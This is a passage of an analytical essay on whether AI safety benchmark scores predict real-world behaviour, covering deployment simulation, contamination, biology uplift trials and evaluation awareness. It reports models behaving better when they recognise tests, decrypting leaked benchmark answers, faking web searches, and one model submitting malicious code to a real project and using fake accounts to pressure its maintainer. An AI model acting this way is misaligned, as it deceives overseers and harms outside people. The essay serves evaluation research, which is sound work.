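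Incident records come closest to actual harm, but they are hard to turn into a rate. A popular chatbot will attract more reports than an obscure one that is just as unsafe, much as some Hewlett-Packard systems had no recorded defects because nobody used them. Incidents are more useful for finding gaps in a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a new model internally saw failures that existing evaluations had missed. The company built new evaluations from those failures and reports that better results on them led to safer behaviour in production. That would be external validation, but the company gives no figures.

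To predict any of these outcomes from a score, a developer needs a prediction system. Suppose three earlier versions of Heron failed on 10%, 6% and 5% of the test prompts and gave 10, 6 and 5 harmful answers per 100,000 queries in use. A simple model is that the rate in use is proportional to the failure rate on the test. The developer estimates the constant from the earlier versions as one harmful answer per 100,000 queries for each percentage point. The current version fails on 8% of prompts, so the developer predicts 8 per 100,000 and records this before looking at any data from real use. If the actual figure is 24, the prediction was wrong by a factor of three. The developer can't learn much about the usual size of the error from one new version, so they would have to repeat the comparison for later versions.

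### A benchmark and a simulation at OpenAI

In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used real data to compare two ways of forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT.

One forecast used Challenging Prompts, a benchmark in OpenAI's system cards that consists of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. For each of nine kinds of disallowed content, the researchers took three earlier models and fitted the line

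log q = α log x + β

where x is the failure rate on the benchmark and q is the rate in production. They then inserted GPT-5.4's benchmark result. This is a complete prediction system, although fitting two parameters to three models leaves little chance of noticing a bad fit.

The other method, deployment simulation, uses real conversations instead of a benchmark. The researchers took conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. The share of bad replies was their forecast for GPT-5.4 after release. The forecast covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including dishonesty such as inventing the results of a tool. A language model graded the simulated replies and, after release, the real ones from about 700,000 conversations in March 2026.

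These are the results for the nine kinds of content that both methods covered, per 100,000 replies:

| Content | Forecast from benchmark | Forecast from simulation | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
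| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The benchmark's forecast was off by a factor of about two or less in seven of the nine rows. But it was too low by a factor of 16 for non-violent wrongdoing and by a factor of more than 30 for extremism. GPT-5.4 had a benchmark failure rate of 0.0% in both categories, and all three earlier models also had a 0.0% rate for extremism. The simulation's largest error in the table was a factor of 3.5.

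A developer may only want to know whether a new model will be better or worse than the last. The benchmark predicted the direction of change correctly in 16 of 27 such comparisons over three successive releases, and the simulation did so in 20. Both were wrong about sexual content between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, where the benchmark failure rate fell from 6.6% to 3.9% but the rate in production rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

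The simulation was also compared with a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues point out that it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the simple forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows beforehand which categories they will be. The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been closer. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences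 between the simulated environment and the real product, which engineers may be able to remove.

The researchers registered forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out and revised them after its release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. In the revised forecasts, the simulation beat the benchmark in eight of nine categories. The researchers later found a mistake in the benchmark forecasts, and correcting it reduced the count to six. Because they made that correction after seeing the outcomes, they do not present the result as confirmatory.

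The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. Some of this correlation comes from the large differences in rates between categories. Someone who predicted the rates knowing only that chatbots often invent facts and rarely praise extremists would also get a high correlation.

These results apply to OpenAI's GPT-5-series reasoning models in ordinary ChatGPT use. The data exclude business customers, software that calls the models directly, temporary chats and people who don't let OpenAI train on their conversations. People planning serious harm may well prefer to use the models in one of these ways. The forecast and observed rates also rely on the same grader, so if it wrongly flagged some kind of harmless reply, both rates would rise and still agree.

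Outsiders can't repeat the study with private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. The rates of misbehaviour in these replies correlated at 0.65 with the rates in production, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the production rates. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers also ranked the five models by WildChat rate and by production rate, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. Errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, which WildChat hardly contains. An outside evaluator could therefore use WildChat to estimate roughly how often a chatbot misbehaves in conversation, but should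 not rely on it for agents.

### When a test finds no failures

The benchmark's two worst forecasts came from tests with no failures, a result that people easily overinterpret. Suppose Heron refuses all of 400 harmful prompts. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

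p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.0075

A perfect score on 400 prompts is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.75%, or up to 75,000 failures in ten million harmful requests like those in the test. If only one query in 1,000 is such a request, ten million queries contain 10,000 of them, and the upper limit is 75 failures.

This limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of trials. To bring it down to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure. The trials must also be independent. If the 400 prompts are 20 requests, each reworded 20 times, and Heron responds the same way to every rewording of a request, the evaluator has only 20 independent trials and a limit of 14%.

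Even very large samples miss rare events. Sheahan and Carroll note that with 100,000 conversations, a behaviour must occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that it produces an unwanted behaviour, even if no actual reply has shown it. Small probabilities matter when there are many prompts or when an attacker makes many attempts.

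They then use the ten riskiest prompts in the test to forecast how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. Under their model, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst one by the same factor. Here is an invented example:

| Riskiest prompt in | p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.0056 | 5.18 |
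| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.021 | 3.89 |

The first two rows come from the test, and 6.91 is 0.75 times 9.21. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives the forecasts. A developer who had seen no prompt work more often than once in 1,000 attempts would then expect one that works about once in 50.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method still clearly outperformed a simpler statistical model, whose forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

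This study validates extrapolating from a small sample of prompts to a large one from the same source. A language model wrote all the prompts, and no real users took part. Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when users' requests differ from the test prompts, as would happen if attackers adapted to the model.

### Biology benchmarks and laboratory work

Some safety scores measure what a model could help people do if it did not refuse. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties from the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical troubleshooting. Many people took such results as a sign that models could soon help a novice make a dangerous virus. Checking that inference requires evidence about what novices can do with a model.

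Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave benchmark questions to 57 novices, some with access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 and some with only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not using the models to their full ability. The study supports the claim that high-scoring models help people answer hard biology questions, but all the work took place on a computer.

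In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They chose the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and the models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in a real laboratory, participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes.

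Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the lower rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

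Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with models also got further through most of the procedures. After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models do not have a very large effect on novices, but only weak evidence about whether they have a modest one.

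Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overstate how much a novice gains because experts write the questions. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 did better. If so, the novices' lack of practical skill can't fully explain the trial's result, and repeating it with current models might give a different one.

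Experts did not foresee the outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict it beforehand, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The median forecast was that 27% would succeed with models and 12% without. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 40% with models and 30% without. People who know the field well can therefore be badly wrong about how benchmark performance translates into success in the lab.

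A more basic limit of the trial as a validation of benchmark scores is that participants could use any of the models. The result therefore describes the models as a group and cannot show whether a model with a higher score helps people more. Testing that would take several trials with models of different ability.

Success in the laboratory also does not necessarily lead to harm. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. These figures are a useful record of informed opinion, but nobody has the data to estimate how likely laboratory success is to lead to harm.

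### Correlations across a few models

An evaluator could calculate the correlation between scores and outcomes, but most studies include too few models to estimate it precisely. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 across 20 independent models. The usual method, which applies the inverse hyperbolic tangent to the correlation and uses a standard error of 1/√(20 − 3), gives a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.77. The score could therefore be nearly useless or very informative. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 on either side would take more than 200 models.

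Models are rarely independent, since many come from the same developer. If 20 related models provide only as much information as 10 independent ones, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.5 runs from −0.19 to 0.86. For the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test, Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers and got an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Treating the models as independent would give roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

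Wang and colleagues also tried to predict how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional workplace scenarios, an outcome less similar to the benchmarks. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. After adjustment for general knowledge, the correlations between scores on three agent-safety benchmarks and avoiding such behaviour ranged from 0.13 to 0.37, and none was clearly different from zero. With about 20 models, a real but moderate relation could easily have gone undetected. The scenarios are themselves a test, so even a strong correlation would not have shown that the scores predict harm.

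Narrow scores may predict behaviour better than broad ones. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that general personality questionnaires poorly predict what a model does in a particular task, and that questions about the specific behaviour predict it better under suitable conditions. A developer who wants to predict bad financial advice should probably test the model's financial advice rather than rely on an overall safety average.

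### Why outcomes are hard to compare with scores

Safeguards added after a test can hide a true relation between score and outcome. Imagine that two chatbots, Heron and Egret, answer 20% and 5% of harmful prompts. Heron's developer sees the result and adds a filter that blocks 95% of its harmful answers. Heron now lets through 1%, while Egret, which has no filter, still lets through 5%. Someone who compared the original scores with these outcomes would conclude that the test had ranked the chatbots in the wrong order, even though its result was correct and had led the developer to add the filter. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by testing each product with any filter in place or by recording what the filter blocked.

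Release decisions cause a similar problem. If developers never release a chatbot that fails more than 10% of a test, all the data from real use will come from chatbots that fail 10% or less. The score might predict little about how behaviour differs among those chatbots and still be very good at identifying unreleased ones that would have behaved worse.

Nobody should release a model to find out whether it leads to the worst harms, such as an epidemic. Hong and colleagues used a stand-in for the dangerous task. Their trial left out steps such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and any conclusion about epidemics also depends on those steps.

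Checking scores against outcomes can take longer than a model stays current. OpenAI could measure GPT-5.4's common failures within three weeks of its release because ChatGPT has so many users, but trials with people take far longer. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that contributed to the laboratory trial, reports that setting it up took a team of four more than a year and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. When the results appeared in February 2026, developers had already replaced the models tested. The relation between scores and outcomes might hold for newer models, but researchers would have to check, especially since newer models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

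### Thresholds as predictions

People who take the goal-driven view of metrics can reasonably reply that a manager can make good use of a score without a theory of what it measures or a precise forecast. The manager only needs a threshold that separates the models that need more work from those that don't. Hewlett-Packard used the cyclomatic number this way, and OpenAI says Deployment Simulation has already informed safeguards and release decisions.

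But a threshold is also a testable prediction, because the manager expects worse outcomes on one side of it than on the other. For example, the 27 comparisons that Williams and colleagues published show how the rule "investigate whenever the failure rate is higher than the previous model's" would have performed with the benchmark and with the simulation.

| Rate used in the rule | Flagged, and production rate rose | Flagged, but it did not rise | Not flagged, but it rose | Not flagged, and it did not rise |
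|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 9 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Simulation | 9 | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Both versions caught 9 of the 14 increases, but the simulation had fewer false alarms. With the benchmark, the production rate rose in 64% of the flagged cases and 38% of the others. If the score were useless and the cases independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. For the simulation's gap, the figure is about one in a hundred. Some of the increases were trivial, such as violence going from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000, and a manager might not mind missing those. The rule could still be worth using with the benchmark if investigations take few resources, but the absence of a flag would be a poor reason to skip an investigation.

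METR notes that, until recently, companies could help rule out serious biological risk by showing that their models scored below experts on benchmarks of dangerous knowledge. This was sensible, since a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be much use for teaching. Most leading models no longer score below experts, but the laboratory trial suggests that reaching this level did not make mid-2025 models very useful to novices, so a high score leaves the risk uncertain.

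A company might still decide to add safeguards whenever a model's score crosses the threshold. If safeguards cost $1, always work, and would prevent a harm costing $1,000, they are worth adding once the chance of that harm exceeds one in 1,000. The company can defend this policy even if most alarms are false, but it needs some estimate of the chance of harm, which the score alone does not provide.

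One benchmark developer interviewed by Li and colleagues said that there are generally no clear consequences for a bad score as opposed to a good one. If no decision depends on a score, there is no threshold to test. METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use between trials. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark. METR accepts that this schedule suits only releases that a company can reverse or restrict later. If anyone can download a model's weights, a trial that finishes six months after release comes too late to change the decision to release it.

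## When the tested system responds to the test

Representational measurement theory developed around objects like rods, which don't change when someone measures them and are the same length the next day. AI systems are harder to measure because a developer can train a chatbot on the test, the chatbot may behave differently when a request looks like a test item, and the product may change a week after the evaluation. Some of these problems also arise with people, who study for exams and slow down near speed cameras.

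Some of these problems put systems in the wrong order, so the score fails internal validation. With others, the score still soundly measures how systems behave on the test but predicts their behavior elsewhere less well.

### Test items in the training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, and published benchmarks are on the web too. When a model has trained on test items, which researchers call contamination, its score partly reflects memory. Let ℓ be the share of items in the training data, m the refusal rate on those items, and a the refusal rate on new requests of the same kind. Then

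score = ℓm + (1 − ℓ)a

Suppose Heron refuses 80% of new harmful requests and Egret refuses 85%. Egret's training data contained none of the benchmark's prompts, but Heron's contained half of them with suitable refusals, and Heron now refuses all of those. Heron therefore scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 90%, compared with Egret's 85%. Reviewers who compared the two on new requests would rank Egret first, so the leak has reversed the ranking and the scores violate the representation condition. Contamination thus damages internal validation, and it also damages external validation because most of what users ask is new.

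Leaked test items can change how models rank, because developers train on different data and a model that finished training before the benchmark came out can't have learned from it. If every model had seen the same items and memorized them equally well, the ranking would stay the same, though with half the items leaked, a ten-point gap would shrink to five.

The obvious check is to compare scores on public and new items. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a public test of school arithmetic. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the gap tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce the public ones. The leading models of the time showed little difference. The study covers only arithmetic, and the effect may be larger or smaller for refusal tests.

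Such comparisons can mislead if the new items are harder. A model that predates the public items can serve as a control, since a drop in its score can't come from having memorized them. The samples also need to be large. If Heron refuses 90 of 100 public prompts and 80 of 100 new ones, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about zero to 20 points.

Models can also find leaked answers during the test. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Some of its answers have appeared online in papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A score obtained that way doesn't measure skill at searching, even if no item was in the training data.

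### Training for the score

If a manager pays programmers by the line, one of them might replace a short loop with fifty separate statements that do the same thing. The program is now longer, so the line count is still a valid measure of length, and its internal validation is unaffected. But the count has become a worse guide to how much work the programmer did, which damages its external validation.

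*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, connects AI evaluation with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the case of the padded program, the law applies only to the measure's use in prediction.

Training can raise a safety score without improving the attribute the score is meant to measure. Suppose a developer trains Heron on requests that resemble a benchmark's. If Heron then refuses harmful requests of every kind more consistently, the score and the attribute have both risen, as intended. If it only refuses requests worded like the benchmark's, the score has risen without the attribute, and internal validation fails much as it does with leaked items. The same is true if Heron has only learned a style of reply that the judge favours. The evaluator can't distinguish these cases by the score alone,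 so they need requests and judges that the developer didn't train for.

A developer can also inflate a score just by choosing among versions. Suppose there are 20 versions of Heron, each with an independent 90% chance of refusing any harmful prompt. If the developer tests them all on 100 prompts and releases the version with the highest score, that score will average about 95%, but the same version will refuse only about 90% of new prompts. This effect is called regression to the mean, and it is the simplest of the four forms of Goodhart's law that Ulurmak and Kurban take from earlier work. They warn against diagnosing any of the four from a suspicious score without evidence of the mechanism. As with an attacker's best prompt, the remedy here is to score the chosen version on new prompts.

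### When a model recognises a test

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. It matters for a score only if behaviour changes as a result. Let r be the share of test requests that a model recognises as a test, t its failure rate on those, and u its failure rate on the rest. The failure rate on the test is then

rt + (1 − r)u

In the following invented example, each chatbot recognises 90% of the test requests and never mistakes a real request for a test.

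| Chatbot | Failure rate when it recognises a test | Failure rate otherwise | Failure rate on the test | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 0% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Egret | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Stork | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Reviewers who read the test replies would rank Heron first, Egret second and Stork third, as the scores do. A fresh set of equally recognisable prompts or a second benchmark would give the same order. Yet Heron is the worst of the three in use. Recognition of the test damages external validation because the scores no longer reflect real behaviour.

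Whether it also damages internal validation depends on which attribute the evaluator meant to measure. The 2% accurately measures how Heron behaves when tested. If the evaluator meant to measure Heron's tendency to refuse harmful requests wherever they come from, the 2% is inaccurate, and comparisons made only within the test cannot reveal the error.

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collects 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Twelve models answered questions about each record, such as whether its main purpose was to complete a practical task or assess the model. Their AUC (the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more likely to be a test than a random real session) ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model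 did best in each of the three proprietary families, with Anthropic's rising from 0.76 to 0.89.

These figures describe what models can do when asked, which may differ from what they notice unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models distinguished test prompts from real ones, and treats this separately from what the models express. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports experiments on 37 open models and concludes that safety claims should specify which kind of awareness was measured. A recognition score therefore needs its own internal validation. In EvalDetectBench, the choice of model that wrote the real conversations accounted for 11% of the variation in verdicts on them and could change how the tested models ranked.

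Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to the effect on behaviour. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge graded each from 1 to 10. A grade of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that grade in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), who reported these figures in the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little idea of how behaviour changed, or even in which direction. The objection is fair because r is of little use without t and u. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

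A small experiment shows how an evaluator could estimate the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

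Fable 5.2 cheated less in both conditions, so the line didn't change the ranking, but it doubled the newer model's advantage from 23 points to 46. An evaluator who saw only the second column would greatly overestimate the improvement on unannounced tasks. Even the 34% could underestimate cheating in real work, since Fable 5.2 may sometimes have recognised the test without the line.

On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But peralice had the impression that the two models exploited weak graders about equally often when the opportunity was less obviously a trap. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, so the size of the effect could easily change with more tasks.

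### The UK AI Security Institute's investigation

The same difficulty arose in a much larger study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

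In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, two to five times each, to find out how common such behaviour is. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
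|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less. They also raised the possibility that they were in a test of alignment (a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The investigators therefore could not tell whether newer models had become better behaved or better at recognising the test. Anthropic, which assessed similar incidents in its own evaluations, has suggested another explanation, that biased reasoning about whether targets were real had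 become less common in newer models, perhaps because of changes in training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree on this point.

Both explanations fit the table, and both could be partly right. To separate them, an evaluator would have to vary how easily the model can recognise the exercise as a test, while keeping the model and the task the same. Until somebody does this, the falling rates are good evidence of better behaviour in these simulations but much weaker evidence about real work.

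Mythos 5's result is easier to interpret because the model rarely mentioned an alignment test during the exercise and had already behaved badly on the real internet. But when the investigators later asked what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers.

Recognition can also make a score look worse than real behaviour. A model that treats its surroundings as a simulation might do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% could be too high an estimate for real exercises. But such statements can be false. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, an evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful actions as important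 evidence even when a model's output claims that nothing is real.

The two zeros in the table should also be interpreted differently. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack, whereas GPT-5.5 sometimes did and mostly cited practical obstacles to going further. If the exercises had been easier, GPT-5.5 might have scored higher while Opus 5.5 stayed at zero.

In a separate experiment, the investigators replayed the original incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. To the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the investigators also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.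 Benchmarks in which models judge whether an action is harmful may therefore measure a different attribute from benchmarks in which models can take that action.

### A system that changes between tests

Unlike a rod's length, a chatbot's behaviour depends on its system prompt, its tools and the random choice of words. Randomness is the easiest of these to handle. Heron can have a stable 92% chance of refusing a request even though individual runs differ, and evaluators can estimate that chance from repeated runs. Changes to the prompt or tools are harder to handle because they may produce a system with a different chance of refusing.

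A limit on a run's length can also affect the score. In the AISI simulations, Opus 4.8 wrote such long reasoning that it reached its text limit in 153 of 200 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think it might have attacked more often in longer evaluations, so its 8% attack rate partly reflects the limit.

Developers also test one configuration and release another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, but its users get the model with those safeguards. Anthropic is also keeping a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it works on reducing false alarms, so the product will later block a different set of requests even if the underlying model stays the same. Similarly,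 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that that model's safeguards block fewer harmless requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch.

If the evaluator keeps good records, none of this makes a score invalid for the configuration and date of the test. Combining results from different systems under one name weakens internal validation. If Heron refuses 90% of requests before an unannounced update and 70% after it, and the evaluator collects half the responses on each side, the reported 80% describes neither system. Such an update is one possible explanation for the large shift in verdicts that researchers found when they repeated a test on one online service after two months. External validation is weaker even with perfect records, because the outcomes come from whatever system the developer is running when they occur.

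The attribute being measured can also change. Li and colleagues, who interviewed developers of safety benchmarks, cite research on hate speech, whose targets and vocabulary change too quickly for a fixed dataset to stay current. An unchanged model may then keep its score while missing more and more of the hate speech people actually write.

### Countermeasures and what they assume

Private items address contamination as long as they stay private. An evaluator who sends them to a developer's online service has to trust the developer not to keep them for training. Replacing items regularly avoids some of that risk, and Ulurmak and Kurban cite LiveBench, which draws its questions from recent sources. But comparing scores across sets assumes that each new set is as difficult as the last and measures the same attribute. Evaluators can check this by keeping some old items in every set and comparing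 results on those, although the old items are the most likely to have leaked. Neither keeping items private nor replacing them prevents a model from recognising that it is taking a test.

Benchmarks also need a date after which people stop relying on them. Li and colleagues found no established norms for retiring or revising benchmarks, whereas software libraries have version numbers and notices that warn users when a version is out of date.

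Tests built from real traffic, such as OpenAI's deployment simulation, make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. They depend on the assumptions that past conversations resemble future ones and that a model can't tell a replay from the original. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues give reason to doubt the second assumption. They removed up to nine messages from the end of real conversations and had another model write replacements. The model family that had produced the original conversation still influenced whether models took it for real use, and this influence did not steadily decline as more messages were replaced. They recommend using conversations produced by the same family as the model under test, which is difficult for outsiders and for anyone testing a new kind of model.

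Evaluators can also make artificial scenarios more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe scenarios that the models they tested could not reliably tell from real deployment data. That result may not last, because newer models have become much better at telling the two apart. In a later post on tests of whether models continue an act of sabotage, UK AISI reports that Opus 4.7 never did. It gives models' growing awareness of being tested as one reason to interpret all of these sabotage results cautiously.

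Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also want evaluators to report recognition rates beside safety scores, so that readers can see how much of the evidence is in doubt. Suppose Heron never fails in 100 independent runs but shows signs of recognising the test in 40 of them. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3% if all the runs are counted, and about 5% if only the other 60 are.

The second figure is safer, but it depends on the evaluator being able to detect recognition that the model doesn't mention, and on the remaining runs representing real use. Models may most easily recognise the most extreme requests as tests, in which case the 60 remaining runs would be the mildest. An experiment that changes only how test-like a task appears would give better evidence, because the evaluator could use it to estimate how much recognition alters the score.

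## Objections to the representational theory and rival accounts

Some philosophers and psychologists don't accept that a score has to meet the representation condition, either because they think the representational theory requires the wrong evidence or because they think a score can be worth using even if it represents no property.

### Error

The theory's axioms are exact, but real comparisons contain error. In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) argue that once answers have a random element, the observed results won't satisfy the axioms. Theorists can restate the axioms for expected values, meaning averages over endless repetitions, but nobody can observe these averages, and the theory was supposed to start from observations.

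The objection is weaker for chatbots than for people. A person who repeats a test remembers it, so independent repetitions can only be imagined. But an evaluator can send Heron the same request 1,000 times in separate sessions and estimate its probability of refusal to within about three percentage points. The evaluator still needs a statistical rule to distinguish real violations of the axioms from noise.

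### Relations that nobody could observe first

The theory also requires comparisons that people can observe before assigning numbers, but much of physics did not develop that way. Eran Tal's *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Hasok Chang's history of temperature. People began with a rough ordering from hot to cold, and thermoscopes and then thermometers gradually made the concept more precise. Nobody could have observed equal steps of temperature at the start, because different fluids expand at different rates and the choice of fluid determined which steps counted as equal.

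Theory can also come before good measurements. Under Dalton's law, elements combine in whole-number proportions by weight. The law at first conflicted with some of the best data, and Thomas Kuhn pointed out that chemists improved their techniques by assuming it was true.

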